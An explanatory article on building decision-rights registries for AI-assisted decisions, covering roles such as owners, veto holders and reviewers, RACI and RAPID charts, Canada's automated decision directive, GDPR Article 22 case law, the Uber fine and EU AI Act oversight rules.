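# Decision-rights registries for decisions that involve AI: required participants, veto holders and escalation paths

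## What a decision-rights registry is and what it records

A decision-rights registry is a maintained record of who must take part in a given kind of decision, who can block it, whom the organisation must consult, and where the matter goes when those people disagree or a system fails. It is most useful for high-stakes decisions in which an AI system makes the recommendation and a person formally makes the final decision. No standard of this name exists, so anyone building a registry has to assemble it from management practice, law, voting theory and computer security. A decision-rights registry lists decisions and the people who hold power over them, unlike public algorithm registers and registers of AI agents, which list systems.

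In a hypothetical case, a county benefits office uses a model to score claims for signs of fraud. When one claim scores high, a caseworker's screen shows "suspend payment". She has sixty more flagged claims to clear that afternoon, so she clicks "approve" and the payments stop. The suspension turns out to be wrong. When the claimant's lawyer asks who decided, everyone involved answers truthfully. The caseworker says she confirmed that the file was complete, while her manager believes that caseworkers make these decisions. The data team set the score at which claims are flagged but never saw this claim, and the vendor's contract describes the output as advisory.

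### The roles

A decision right is the recognised power to take, approve, block or speak on a given kind of decision. The registry has one entry for each kind of decision, assigning those powers to particular people or posts.

The decision owner is the named person who answers for the decision and its results. In the benefits office, that might be the head of claims, who never opens most of the files. A required participant is a person or role that must take part for the decision to be valid under the registry. A veto holder can stop the decision alone by refusing it. A consultee, such as the claimant, has a right to be heard but cannot block the decision. A reviewer examines an AI recommendation before it takes effect and can change the outcome. A caseworker whose screen offers only an "approve" button is not a reviewer, whatever her job title, because she cannot change the outcome. One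 person can hold several roles, and a reviewer will usually also be a required participant.

Several laws depend on whether the reviewer really influenced the decision. This test is called meaningful human involvement, though each law words it differently. A common reason for failing it is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

The roles differ most when something goes wrong:

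| Role | The person objects | The person does not reply in time | Nobody asks the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required participant | The decision can still pass if enough others approve | The decision cannot take effect | The decision is invalid |
| Veto holder | The decision stops | The decision goes ahead, unless the entry counts silence as refusal | The owner must reopen the decision |
| Consultee | The decision can go ahead, with the objection on file | The decision goes ahead | The owner must hear the person before the decision can stand |

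A registry entry that requires a signature needs to state what the signature means. If signing means "I agree", everyone who must sign has a veto, whether or not the organisation intended to give them one. If it means "I have examined this", a person who disagrees can sign, record the dissent and leave the result to the approval rule, which sets the combinations of people whose approval is enough, such as two of three. Even then, someone can stall the decision by never signing, so the entry also needs a substitute or a deadline.

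Groups also need a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision. Separation of duties requires different people to carry out different steps of the same decision, so the analyst who sets the fraud threshold could not also approve suspensions. An escalation path is the ordered list of people who receive an unresolved decision, with triggers and deadlines. The default outcome is what happens if nobody decides in time. In the benefits office, whoever wrote the software has already chosen whether payment continues or stops while a flag is unread, unless a manager has made that choice.

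### Where the parts come from

The nearest legal precedent is the register of delegations. In Western Australia, the Local Government Act 1995 lets a council delegate powers to its chief executive, who can pass them on to other staff, and the council must review its delegations every financial year. The Shire of Manjimup's *Delegations Register* states that a register must be kept and that anyone who uses a delegated power must record doing so. The chief executive's office checks those records every quarter, according to the shire's *Delegated Authority* page. The Shire of Dalwallinu's *Register of Delegations* (2026) also lists the legislation or council policy that gives each power to delegate. The United Nations (2019) manages all of the Secretary-General's delegations through an online portal. Any matter not delegated stays with the Secretary-General, so a decision still has an owner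 if the paperwork omits it.

A council that delegates a power also keeps it, as the Government of Western Australia's *Delegations, Authorisations and Acting Through* explains. Two parties can therefore hold the same right at once, which matters when establishing who decided. A delegation register mainly records who may act in the council's name, so it is not the natural place to look for who else had to take part or what a machine contributed.

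A list of delegations also doesn't show who should hold each power. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) gives an economic answer. It defines a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action", which is narrower than the sense above. Some knowledge, such as prices and quantities, is easy to pass on, while an operator's familiarity with the quirks of one machine is hard to pass on. An organisation can therefore pass the knowledge to the person who has the right, or give the right to the person who has the knowledge. Moving the right down the hierarchy reduces losses from deciding on poor information but increases losses from people pursuing their own aims. The best level is the one at which moving the right a further step down would increase the second kind of loss by as much as it reduced the first.

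Jensen and Meckling count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it. Buying a physics book, for example, does not transfer knowledge of physics. By that standard, a fraud score on a screen gives the caseworker very little knowledge. An office that wants her to decide has to give her the grounds for the score and the time to read them, or else assign the decision right to someone who already has both.

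Decision-rights registries also split decisions into steps, with one set of people initiating and implementing proposals and another ratifying them and monitoring the results. This split comes from Fama and Jensen, who treat the allocation of these steps as one of the central contracts of any organisation. In the benefits office, the model now initiates proposals and the caseworker ratifies them.

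Whether she really ratifies is the subject of Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Formal authority is the right to decide; real authority is effective control over what happens. In their model a principal holds the formal right and an agent proposes a project. The agent discovers what the projects are worth with probability *e*, the principal with probability *E*, and each pays more for a better chance of finding out. A principal who finds out picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. One who does not find out does best to accept the agent's proposal, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two parties' interests coincide. Her expected payoff is

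*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is her cost of becoming informed. The agent has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*.

The fraud model's role is loosely analogous to that of the agent in Aghion and Tirole's model, although software has no career to advance. If the system makes a recommendation on every claim and the caseworker properly investigates one in ten, the recommendation determines the outcome of the other nine. The caseworker is in one respect worse off than the principal. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who has learned nothing prefers to admit it and recommend no project. A system that scores every claim, however thin the data, doesn't warn the caseworker when it has little basis for a score.

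On this account, people rubber-stamp because approving is their best option when they have the right to refuse but lack the information to use it, not because they are lazy. Overload and urgency make rubber-stamping more common. Adding superiors can too, because each then gains less from investigating, and a second signature from someone equally rushed may add no scrutiny. Aghion and Tirole also mention outside thesis examiners, who can do little but pass a thesis if they first get involved once it is finished. Reviewers who first see a case at the "approve" screen are in much the same position.

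The theory has not been well tested for AI at work. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found that only 14 had direct evidence on how decision authority is allocated.

### RACI, RAPID and what they leave out

The remaining parts of a registry come from role charts. *Responsibility Charting in Corrections*, written by Gilmore and Nelson in the late 1970s, describes how the Michigan Department of Corrections used one after splitting its field services into regions. Managers listed 35 recurring decisions, and each voted separately on who played what role in them. Ten people gave the central office the power to approve leases, which the reorganisation was meant to remove. After discussion, the group agreed that the central office did not even need to be told about leases.

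Gilmore and Nelson's chart used four letters. R marked the person responsible for taking the initiative, A ("approve") marked a person who could sign off or veto, C marked a person to consult who had no veto, and I marked a person to inform afterwards.

In RACI, the version now common, the A stands for "accountable". Smith and Erwin, in *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, give the accountable person both the yes-or-no authority and the veto, and allow only one A for each action. Gilmore and Nelson had already warned that having many approvers makes it easy to shift blame, and the single A fixes this. But RACI has no letter for a second person who can stop a decision without being accountable for it, such as a lawyer who may halt an unlawful suspension but does not answer for the benefits budget.

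The letters also cannot express a quorum, a deadline or a default outcome. Smith and Erwin suggest a supplementary table with a "when" column, which could hold a deadline, but the table has no column for what happens if the deadline is missed.

Even the existing RACI letters cause confusion. In *What Companies Get Wrong About Decision Rights*, Greer, Jordan and Sytch (2026) asked 30 partners at a consultancy that had used RACI for years which role had the final say. Half said the accountable person and half said the responsible person. Published guides also disagree about what the responsible person does. Smith and Erwin say that person does the work, while Greer and her co-authors say that person joins the debate before the decision. McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* recommends replacing the chart with one in which only "deciders" have votes, though McKinsey is promoting its own alternative.

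RAPID, from the consultancy Bain, separates the powers better. The letters stand for recommend, agree, perform, input and decide. In *Who Has the D?*, Rogers and Blenko (2006) gave the people who "agree" a veto, but if they and the recommender could not settle the matter, it went to the person who decides. Bain now states that people in this role have no veto and that the decider may go ahead over their objection. So a company that wrote "A: legal department" in 2006 and one that writes it today may have given their lawyers different powers. A registry avoids this ambiguity by recording the effect of a refusal in words.

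Neither chart makes clear where an AI system belongs. Bain & Company puts AI under "input", the advisory role, giving the example of a demand forecast that a buyer may trust or adjust. But a system that displays "suspend payment" on a screen is acting as a recommender, and Bain says a good recommender's proposals are usually accepted. McDaniel (2026), writing for the research firm Gartner, advises companies to find every task in their RACI charts where the "responsible" work is a repetitive digital process. After that exercise, the chart may list software as responsible and a person as accountable without stating what the person has to check.

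### The fields of an entry

An entry needs fourteen fields. The right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent in a RACI chart.

| Field | What goes in it | RACI |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The kind of decision, narrow enough that two readers would sort the same cases into it | Row of the chart |
| Trigger | The event that starts the process | None |
| AI role | What the system supplies, and what it may do without a person | None |
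| Decision owner | The one named person who answers for the result | A |
| Required participants | The people or posts whose absence makes the decision invalid, reviewers included | R, in part |
| Veto holders | Who can refuse alone, and on what grounds | Part of A |
| Consultees | Whom the owner must hear before deciding | C |
| Approval rule | Which combinations of people are enough, with a quorum for any group | None |
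| Time allowed | The deadline for each step, and the least time a reviewer gets | None |
| Default outcome | What happens if the deadline passes without a decision | None |
| Escalation path | Who receives an unresolved case, in what order and how soon | None |
| Legal basis | The statute, contract or delegation behind the owner's power | None |
| Evidence kept | What the organisation stores to show who saw what, and when | None |
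| Review date | When the owner must confirm or rewrite the entry | None |

RACI's fourth letter, "informed", has no field of its own, because a person who only hears the result afterwards holds no decision right.

A registry should record the grounds for a veto as carefully as the name of its holder. Bain & Company describes a medical device maker whose compliance staff had to approve marketing brochures and came to use that power over everything in them, including the colours. Production slowed until the company limited their say to whether the text met federal regulations.

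The AI role is the field most likely to go out of date. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, objects to fixed approval rules for this reason. He proposes giving the AI's recommendation a weight between 0 and 1, adjusted as evidence about the system's reliability comes in, and giving the remaining weight to an independently validated alternative. In Dixon's simulations, this did best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high, but a simpler rule that shifted weight back towards the alternative did better when the AI was persistently poor. Benefits are either suspended or not, so nobody can average two recommendations about suspending them, but a registry entry can still apply the idea by stating the error rate at which the system should no longer make recommendations.

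### What it should prevent, and the case against it

With such an entry, the benefits office could have told the lawyer within a minute that the head of claims owns suspensions, that the caseworker reviews them, and that the file shows what she opened before she clicked. Creating the entry would have helped even more, because someone filling in the "time allowed" field would have had to write down how long a caseworker gets for each claim, and a manager would have had to put a name to that figure. A registry should also prevent other ordinary failures: two people each believe the other decided, nobody invites a legally required participant, or an unanswered message counts as consent.

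The main objection to a registry is that it adds delay and paperwork, and there is evidence for it. Greer and her co-authors describe an e-commerce company whose managers listed thousands of decisions in spreadsheets, each with its own role chart. Teams opened the spreadsheets once. Rogers and Blenko, who promote such charts, warn that too many rules can make a decision process unworkable and that too many vetoes make it hard for anyone to advance a proposal. Gilmore and Nelson wanted managers to weigh the time each consultation takes against what it adds.

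Written decision rights can also save time. The Shire of Dalwallinu says it delegates to speed up decisions. Bain & Company describes a retail bank where finance and risk staff approved every direct-mail campaign, including exact repeats of earlier ones, until the bank wrote guidelines within which marketing managers could decide alone. Neither the council's statement of purpose nor the consultancy's account of a client includes a measured comparison. They do suggest that the time a registry takes up depends on how many entries it has and whether an entry removes any approvals or only adds them. Some companies that use RAPID apply it only to their top ten or twenty decisions.

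## Choosing which decisions need an entry

To choose the ten or twenty decisions that belong in a registry, an organisation first needs a longer list of candidates. Much of that list is already in existing records. According to the OECD, Canada's federal government compiled the first version of its AI Register from sources such as impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A company could do the same with its software contracts and privacy assessments.

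To turn this list of systems into a list of decisions, someone has to ask what each system's output changes, and for whom. In the benefits office, the fraud model affects which claims a caseworker examines and whether payments stop. The data team also makes a decision when it chooses the score that triggers a flag. That decision affects every claimant, but it is easy to miss because it isn't about any particular one.

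The same kind of system can also do well in one place and badly in another. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play the beer distribution game, a supply chain simulation. Overall, autonomy was only weakly linked to costs, but greater autonomy helped the firms furthest from the customer and harmed those closest.

The first list of decisions should be broad. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) covers software that recommends or decides, as well as software that only shows an official relevant information, warns of something unusual or produces a score.

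### Criteria for sorting

A registry should sort decisions by the larger loss, whether it falls on the organisation or on the person affected. An organisation that counts only its own losses will rate most decisions about other people as minor. For example, a wrongful suspension costs the county very little, but the claimant may lose her home.

Judging whether a decision is reversible takes the same care. The county can repay a suspended benefit in a month, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

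Ambiguity is the extent to which the data leave the answer open. Records show whether an applicant is over 65, but deciding whether a pattern of bank deposits amounts to fraud takes judgement. Decisions with low ambiguity are easier to automate, but mistakes caused by a wrong record are no less harmful.

The number of people affected matters because a model repeats its errors. A model with a 1% error rate gets 2,000 of 200,000 claims wrong, possibly all for the same reason, while a careless caseworker's mistakes are limited to her own files.

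If decisions take effect before a person has time to check them, nobody can approve each one. The entry then has to set limits in advance and name someone who can stop the system.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, according to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* from the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority. Any such decision needs a full entry regardless of how it rates on the other criteria, as does any decision in the EU's high-risk category or the US federal category of high-impact AI.

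Minor decisions still need a record. The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk uses but wants it defined and documented in all cases. A short entry listing the decision, its owner and a review date would be a reasonable minimum.

### The AI Decision Matrix

Two of these criteria, ambiguity and risk, are the axes of a scheme in *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, published in June 2026 by the Center for Information Systems Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper defines risk as the financial, operational or reputational impact of getting a decision wrong, and includes reversibility in it. It also breaks each decision into three stages. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what would count as success. Acting means gathering information, weighing options, and authorising and carrying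 out a choice. Learning means monitoring the results, answering for them and updating the system.

| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Frame | Act | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | People write the rules in advance | AI | AI, with a human process owner watching for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | People set the risk tolerance and guardrails | AI, with people monitoring and handling exceptions | A human risk owner who has authority to change the system |
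| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI together, revising as they go | AI, with people monitoring | The people or teams using the AI |
| Strategic | High | High | A human executive sponsor | People, with AI in support | The executive sponsor |

In the benefits office, the data team framed the suspension decision when it set the threshold, and the caseworker acted, but nobody was responsible for learning from the decision.

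The examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents running in early 2026. Its routine case is choosing the audience for a marketing campaign. An agent turns a marketer's request into a database query, which has cut the time this takes by 60%, and marketers still review the audience before launch. The consequential case is whether an agent may act for a customer, such as by upgrading a phone plan. Leaders decided that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and used that limit to work out which interactions to automate. The exploratory case is developing campaign ideas and content, which AI generates and staff choose from based on fit. The strategic case is balancing network demand and capacity. Fifteen agents analyse network data, and a supervising agent recommends how to manage power use. People lead the decision because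 it involves trading reliability against cost and customers' experience.

One NZ requires every agent it deploys to have a named business owner, who is accountable for its outcomes and for what the company learns from it. For an agent that reconciles financial accounts, the owner was the chief financial officer, while a finance leader working inside the AI team looked after it day to day. This role is similar to the decision owner in a registry, but it is attached to an agent rather than a decision. In a registry, an agent that contributes to three decisions may need three owners.

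A decision can also change type even when the software's name stays the same. One NZ's marketing teams are now developing campaigns that AI agents run from end to end, which MIT CISR treats as a move from exploratory to strategic. A registry entry written when staff still chose every advertisement would be out of date.

The matrix is based on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. One NZ approved some of the material about itself. The interviews illustrate the matrix, but the researchers did not compare companies that use it with companies that don't, so nobody knows yet whether it improves decisions. The 60% figure measures time saved, not whether the campaigns reached the right customers.

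### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal departments use to make an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. An administrative decision is one that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's "legal rights, privileges or interests". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a system is covered even if an officer makes the final decision.

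The level comes from a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If *R* is the risk score and *M* the mitigation score, the final score *S* is

*S* = *R* when *M* is below 80% of 77, and
*S* = 0.85 × *R* when *M* is 80% of 77 or more.

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, gives one of four levels. The level determines how much people must be involved in each decision and who must approve the system before it goes into use.

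| Level | Score | Likely effects | Human involvement | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and easily reversed | The system may decide alone; people check its quality and can override it | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | As for Level I | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and possibly ongoing | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | Deputy head, the department's top official |
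| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | As for Level III | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Canadian government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The last two columns follow the draft of that amendment, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The 2023 version already required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, with approval from the deputy head or the Treasury Board. The draft added the assistant deputy minister's approval, the power to override and an explicit duty to review outputs, so a department should check those three additions against the Directive now in force.

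One odd effect of the scoring is that safeguards can remove the requirement for a human decision. Suppose a system scores 95 of the 169 risk points, or 56%. That puts it at Level III, where a person must make each final decision. If the department then earns 62 mitigation points for measures such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protections, the score falls to about 81, or 48%. The system is now at Level II and may decide without a person. The safeguards make errors less likely, but a claimant affected by one of the remaining errors loses just as much.

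Adding up points also lets a good answer in one area hide a terrible one in another. The questions about the decision and its impact carry 60 points, or 36% of the total. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them and no points elsewhere would reach only Level II. Few real systems would score nothing on data or design, but a registry should still treat severe, irreversible harm as enough to require a full entry.

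Departments that don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since it gives no credit for a safeguard that may not exist, but on risk questions not knowing the answer lowers the level. A registry should instead assume the worst answer until somebody finds out the real one.

The timing rules are worth copying. Departments complete the assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes into use. They must then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for Levels III and IV, and for systems that affect many people.

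### Five decisions under both schemes

The Canadian levels below are estimates based on the Directive's descriptions, because only a completed questionnaire gives an actual level. They also assume that a Canadian federal department runs the four public services.

| Decision | AI Decision Matrix | Canada's Directive | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a fishing licence when the applicant meets every listed condition | Routine: AI acts | Level I: the system may decide alone | Yes |
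| Ending a disability benefit because recorded income exceeds a fixed limit | Consequential: AI acts, people handle exceptions | Level III: a person makes each final decision | No |
| Suspending a benefit because of a fraud score | Strategic if the claimant's loss counts, exploratory if only the office's does | Level III: a person makes each final decision | Only if the claimant's loss counts |
| Choosing which applicants for a public-service job get an interview | Strategic: people lead | Level II or III | Not at Level II, where the system may decide alone |
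| Balancing power use across a phone network | Strategic: people lead | Outside the Directive | No |

The matrix and the Directive disagree most about the disability benefit. Under the matrix, a clear rule makes automation acceptable even when mistakes have serious consequences, but the Directive's rule for Level III has no exception for clear-cut cases. The value of a human decision depends on whether the reviewer can find out something the system doesn't know, and the entry should state what that is. Supporters of the matrix could fairly say that a caseworker who sees only the same income record adds nothing by comparing two numbers that a computer has already compared. But if she can telephone the claimant, she may discover that the income belongs to someone else with the same name.

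Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making does not cover AI that balances a phone network's power use, because that is not an administrative decision about a client. It also excludes AI that supports policy decisions, however many people the policy affects (Government of Canada, 2024). Those limits make sense for a rule about fair treatment of individuals, but an organisation that copied them for its registry would have no entry for a decision that could cut off a town's emergency calls.

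A registry can combine the two schemes by giving a full entry to any decision that has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, or that could cause severe or irreversible harm to anyone. Ambiguity, numbers and speed then help determine which other decisions need more than a short entry.

### Decisions that escape the threshold

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay below it. The benefits office could replace "suspend payment" with three smaller steps, in which software puts a hold on the claim, sends a letter asking for documents, and closes the claim if no reply arrives within fourteen days. Each step looks minor, but the claimant loses the money without anyone having decided to suspend payment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat counts partial and intermediate decisions, so the Directive would cover all three steps. But if the steps ran on three systems with separate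 questionnaires, each might get a low score. The remedy is to define the decision by its final effect on the person and sort all the steps together.

AI agents can split decisions without anyone intending it. Trumpler and colleagues describe how an agent can break a goal into tasks while running, then reorder them or pass them to other agents. Nobody can list these tasks in a registry beforehand. They also mention software that handles a long tail of supplier negotiations for Walmart, where each contract may be small although the total is not. An agent's registry entry should therefore cover the goal and set a cumulative limit, such as monthly spending or the number of claims put on hold in a week. Once the agent reaches that limit, the next case should go to a person.

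A ranking or shortlist can be a decision even when a person chooses from it, and overlooking this is the other common error. If software ranks 400 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20, the software has rejected the other 380. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), found that most employers thought their automated recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated ones.

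Sorting people into groups can have a similar effect even when an official looks at every case. *When is a decision automated* describes a tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers scrutinised applicants more or less closely depending on their level. The practice stayed unknown until 2020, when the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the law firm Foxglove challenged it as discriminatory.

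A short entry may be enough for a ranking if officials eventually give every case the same attention, because the order then changes only how long people wait. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a tool for prioritising Employment Insurance claims at the lowest impact level, with a score of 30 under an older questionnaire. Even a delay can be serious for someone with no other income, so the owner should check how long the people at the bottom of the list wait. If people below a certain rank get no attention, the entry should name whoever chose the cut-off and record how many people fell below it.

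## Human reviewers required by European and British law

European and British law requires human involvement in many decisions about individuals, so an organisation does not choose everyone named in a registry entry. A reviewer may examine a claim before the decision takes effect, in time to prevent a wrongful suspension, or hear a complaint afterwards, when it is only possible to reverse the suspension. If the entry just reads "human review", the caseworker and the claimant cannot know which to expect.

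### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, as Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). The GDPR's own example of a similarly significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Suspending a claimant's payments would also qualify.

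The EU's data protection authorities said in their 2017 guidelines that the article, though worded as a "right", is a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. The EU Court of Justice has since read it the same way. Under the guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The review must also happen before the decision takes effect. If payments stop on Monday and a caseworker first looks at the file on Thursday, software alone made the decision to stop them.

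Three exceptions allow a solely automated decision: it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person gives explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. Rijo notes that an organisation using sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, needs explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest.

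An organisation can therefore put a reviewer into every decision, which takes the decision outside Article 22, or automate under an exception. The entry's legal basis field should state which. If the organisation relies on a reviewer, that person is a required participant, and the default outcome cannot be suspension, because the software would be deciding alone whenever the reviewer ran out of time. If it relies on an exception, the escalation path must name whoever hears the claimant's challenge.

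The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The change would also have let companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The proposal had not become law by mid-October 2026, when Rijo described it as a change the Commission had tried to make and presented the existing article as the current rule.

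### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a loan because of a SCHUFA score, the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

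The Court of Justice disagreed on 7 December 2023, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise applicants would have nobody to ask for an explanation, since the bank doesn't know how the agency calculated the score and the agency would have no duty under Article 22 to explain it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

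In the benefits office, the vendor's contract describes the fraud score as advisory. That wording matters little after SCHUFA, because the ruling depends on how caseworkers use the score. If the vendor calculates the score and caseworkers nearly always follow it, the vendor may be making automated decisions about claimants it has never dealt with. If the county runs the model itself, it is responsible either way, and the only question is whether its caseworkers actually review the scores.

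The Court did not define "strongly". An office whose caseworkers follow 95 flags out of 100 could argue that they examined each claim and the model was usually right. The percentage alone can't show whether that is true. A registry entry should therefore record who calculates the score and how often staff depart from it, and the office should keep evidence of what the reviewer read in each case.

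In a later ruling, in February 2025, the Court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person's data. According to Rijo, a company that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to the competent authority or court and cannot simply refuse to answer. A benefits office can give the claimant an explanation only if its vendor provides one, so the contract should require the vendor to do so.

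### The Uber fine

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts and telling drivers too little about it. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights association took to the French regulator, the CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

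Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, the Dutch authority found, removed some of them permanently. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority counted all of these as automated decisions because no human took part in them. The decisions were significant because a blocked driver can't earn money through Uber.

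Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that drivers could dispute suspensions under its policies. It said it never made a fraud suspension permanent without human review and had never automated permanent deactivation for low ratings. Uber called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, saying it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the other four years and everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The Dutch authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover.

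Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board, and has appealed. No court has given a final ruling. For now, the decision is a reason to include temporary measures in a registry, since a suspended driver loses the week's income even if the account is later restored. The authority also did not consider it enough that drivers could dispute a suspension afterwards.

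The dispute over permanent deactivations is about whether an Uber employee made each decision, and a good registry would help to resolve it. The best evidence that an employee did would be a record of who it was, what they read and when.

### The Dutch regulator's guidance on reviewers

The Dutch authority found no human involvement at Uber, so the case does not settle how much would have been enough. The authority had already addressed that question in guidance it published in July 2025. The consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), divides the subject into the human reviewer, the technology, the process and governance.

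A reviewer should be able to use information that the model lacks. In the draft's examples, a person would quickly see that a misplaced comma makes an ordinary amount look like fraud, or that an address field is empty because the address is protected. Another model flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices a dentist's appointment. If reviewers have no discretion to decide whether such facts matter, the decision may still count as solely automated, even though somebody looked at it.

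Reviewers also need freedom from pressure. In another of the draft's examples, a firm that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to find for policyholders too often. That instruction would undermine the reviewers even if they had a working "reject" button and the right training. A registry entry that records a reviewer's powers should therefore also record any targets that affect how the reviewer uses them.

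Even a reviewer under no such pressure may find it hard to overrule a score. The draft describes an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, then sees that an algorithm has scored the applicant 9 for leadership based on the cover letter. The interviewer is relying on experience and can't explain that judgement as precisely as a score. A registry entry can help by stating what reasons are good enough to depart from the recommendation. Otherwise reviewers may assume they need proof that the model is wrong.

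Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also sees reasons to limit a reviewer's discretion. People have their own biases, and asking someone for more information can burden them. An algorithm may be better than a person at checking some facts, such as whether an applicant has the minimum years of experience.

The final guidance calls for manageable workloads, real authority to override, and monitoring that includes override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. With four hours to review sixty flagged claims, the caseworker in the benefits office would have four minutes for each.

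Digital Policy Alert calls these points requirements, but the regulator's own announcement, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents the guidance as practical help. Missing one item is therefore not automatically a breach of the GDPR, although the authority that wrote the guidance also decides whom to fine.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Its high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits, and systems that employers use to hire, evaluate or dismiss people. Article 14 applies to the company that develops the system (the provider), and Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

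Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The article mentions automation bias by name. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) warns that an override gives little assurance if staff don't understand it, managers discourage its use or there is no time to use it.

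Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. A registry entry should therefore name the overseer, record their training and state that they can stop the system without first asking the manager whose targets depend on it.

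Neither article requires a person to approve every output. A benefits office could let its fraud model suspend claims automatically while a well-trained supervisor monitors it, with full power to halt it. That might satisfy Article 26, but the office would still breach Article 22 of the GDPR unless an exception applied. The overseer of a system and the reviewer of a decision therefore need separate entries in the registry, even if one person does both jobs.

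The AI Act sets an approval rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera feed against a database. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's recitals allow one of them to be the person operating the system. A registry should record the rule as "two of two", since a single refusal stops the action. It should also hide the first person's answer from the second to keep the checks separate. Article 12 requires the logs to identify the people who verified each match.

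This rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller with their passport photograph. EU or national lawmakers can also lift the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two confirmations disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of remote identification, so this second exception could remove much of the protection. An agency that relies on it should cite the law that lifts the rule in its registry entry, because the AI Act doesn't exempt agencies automatically.

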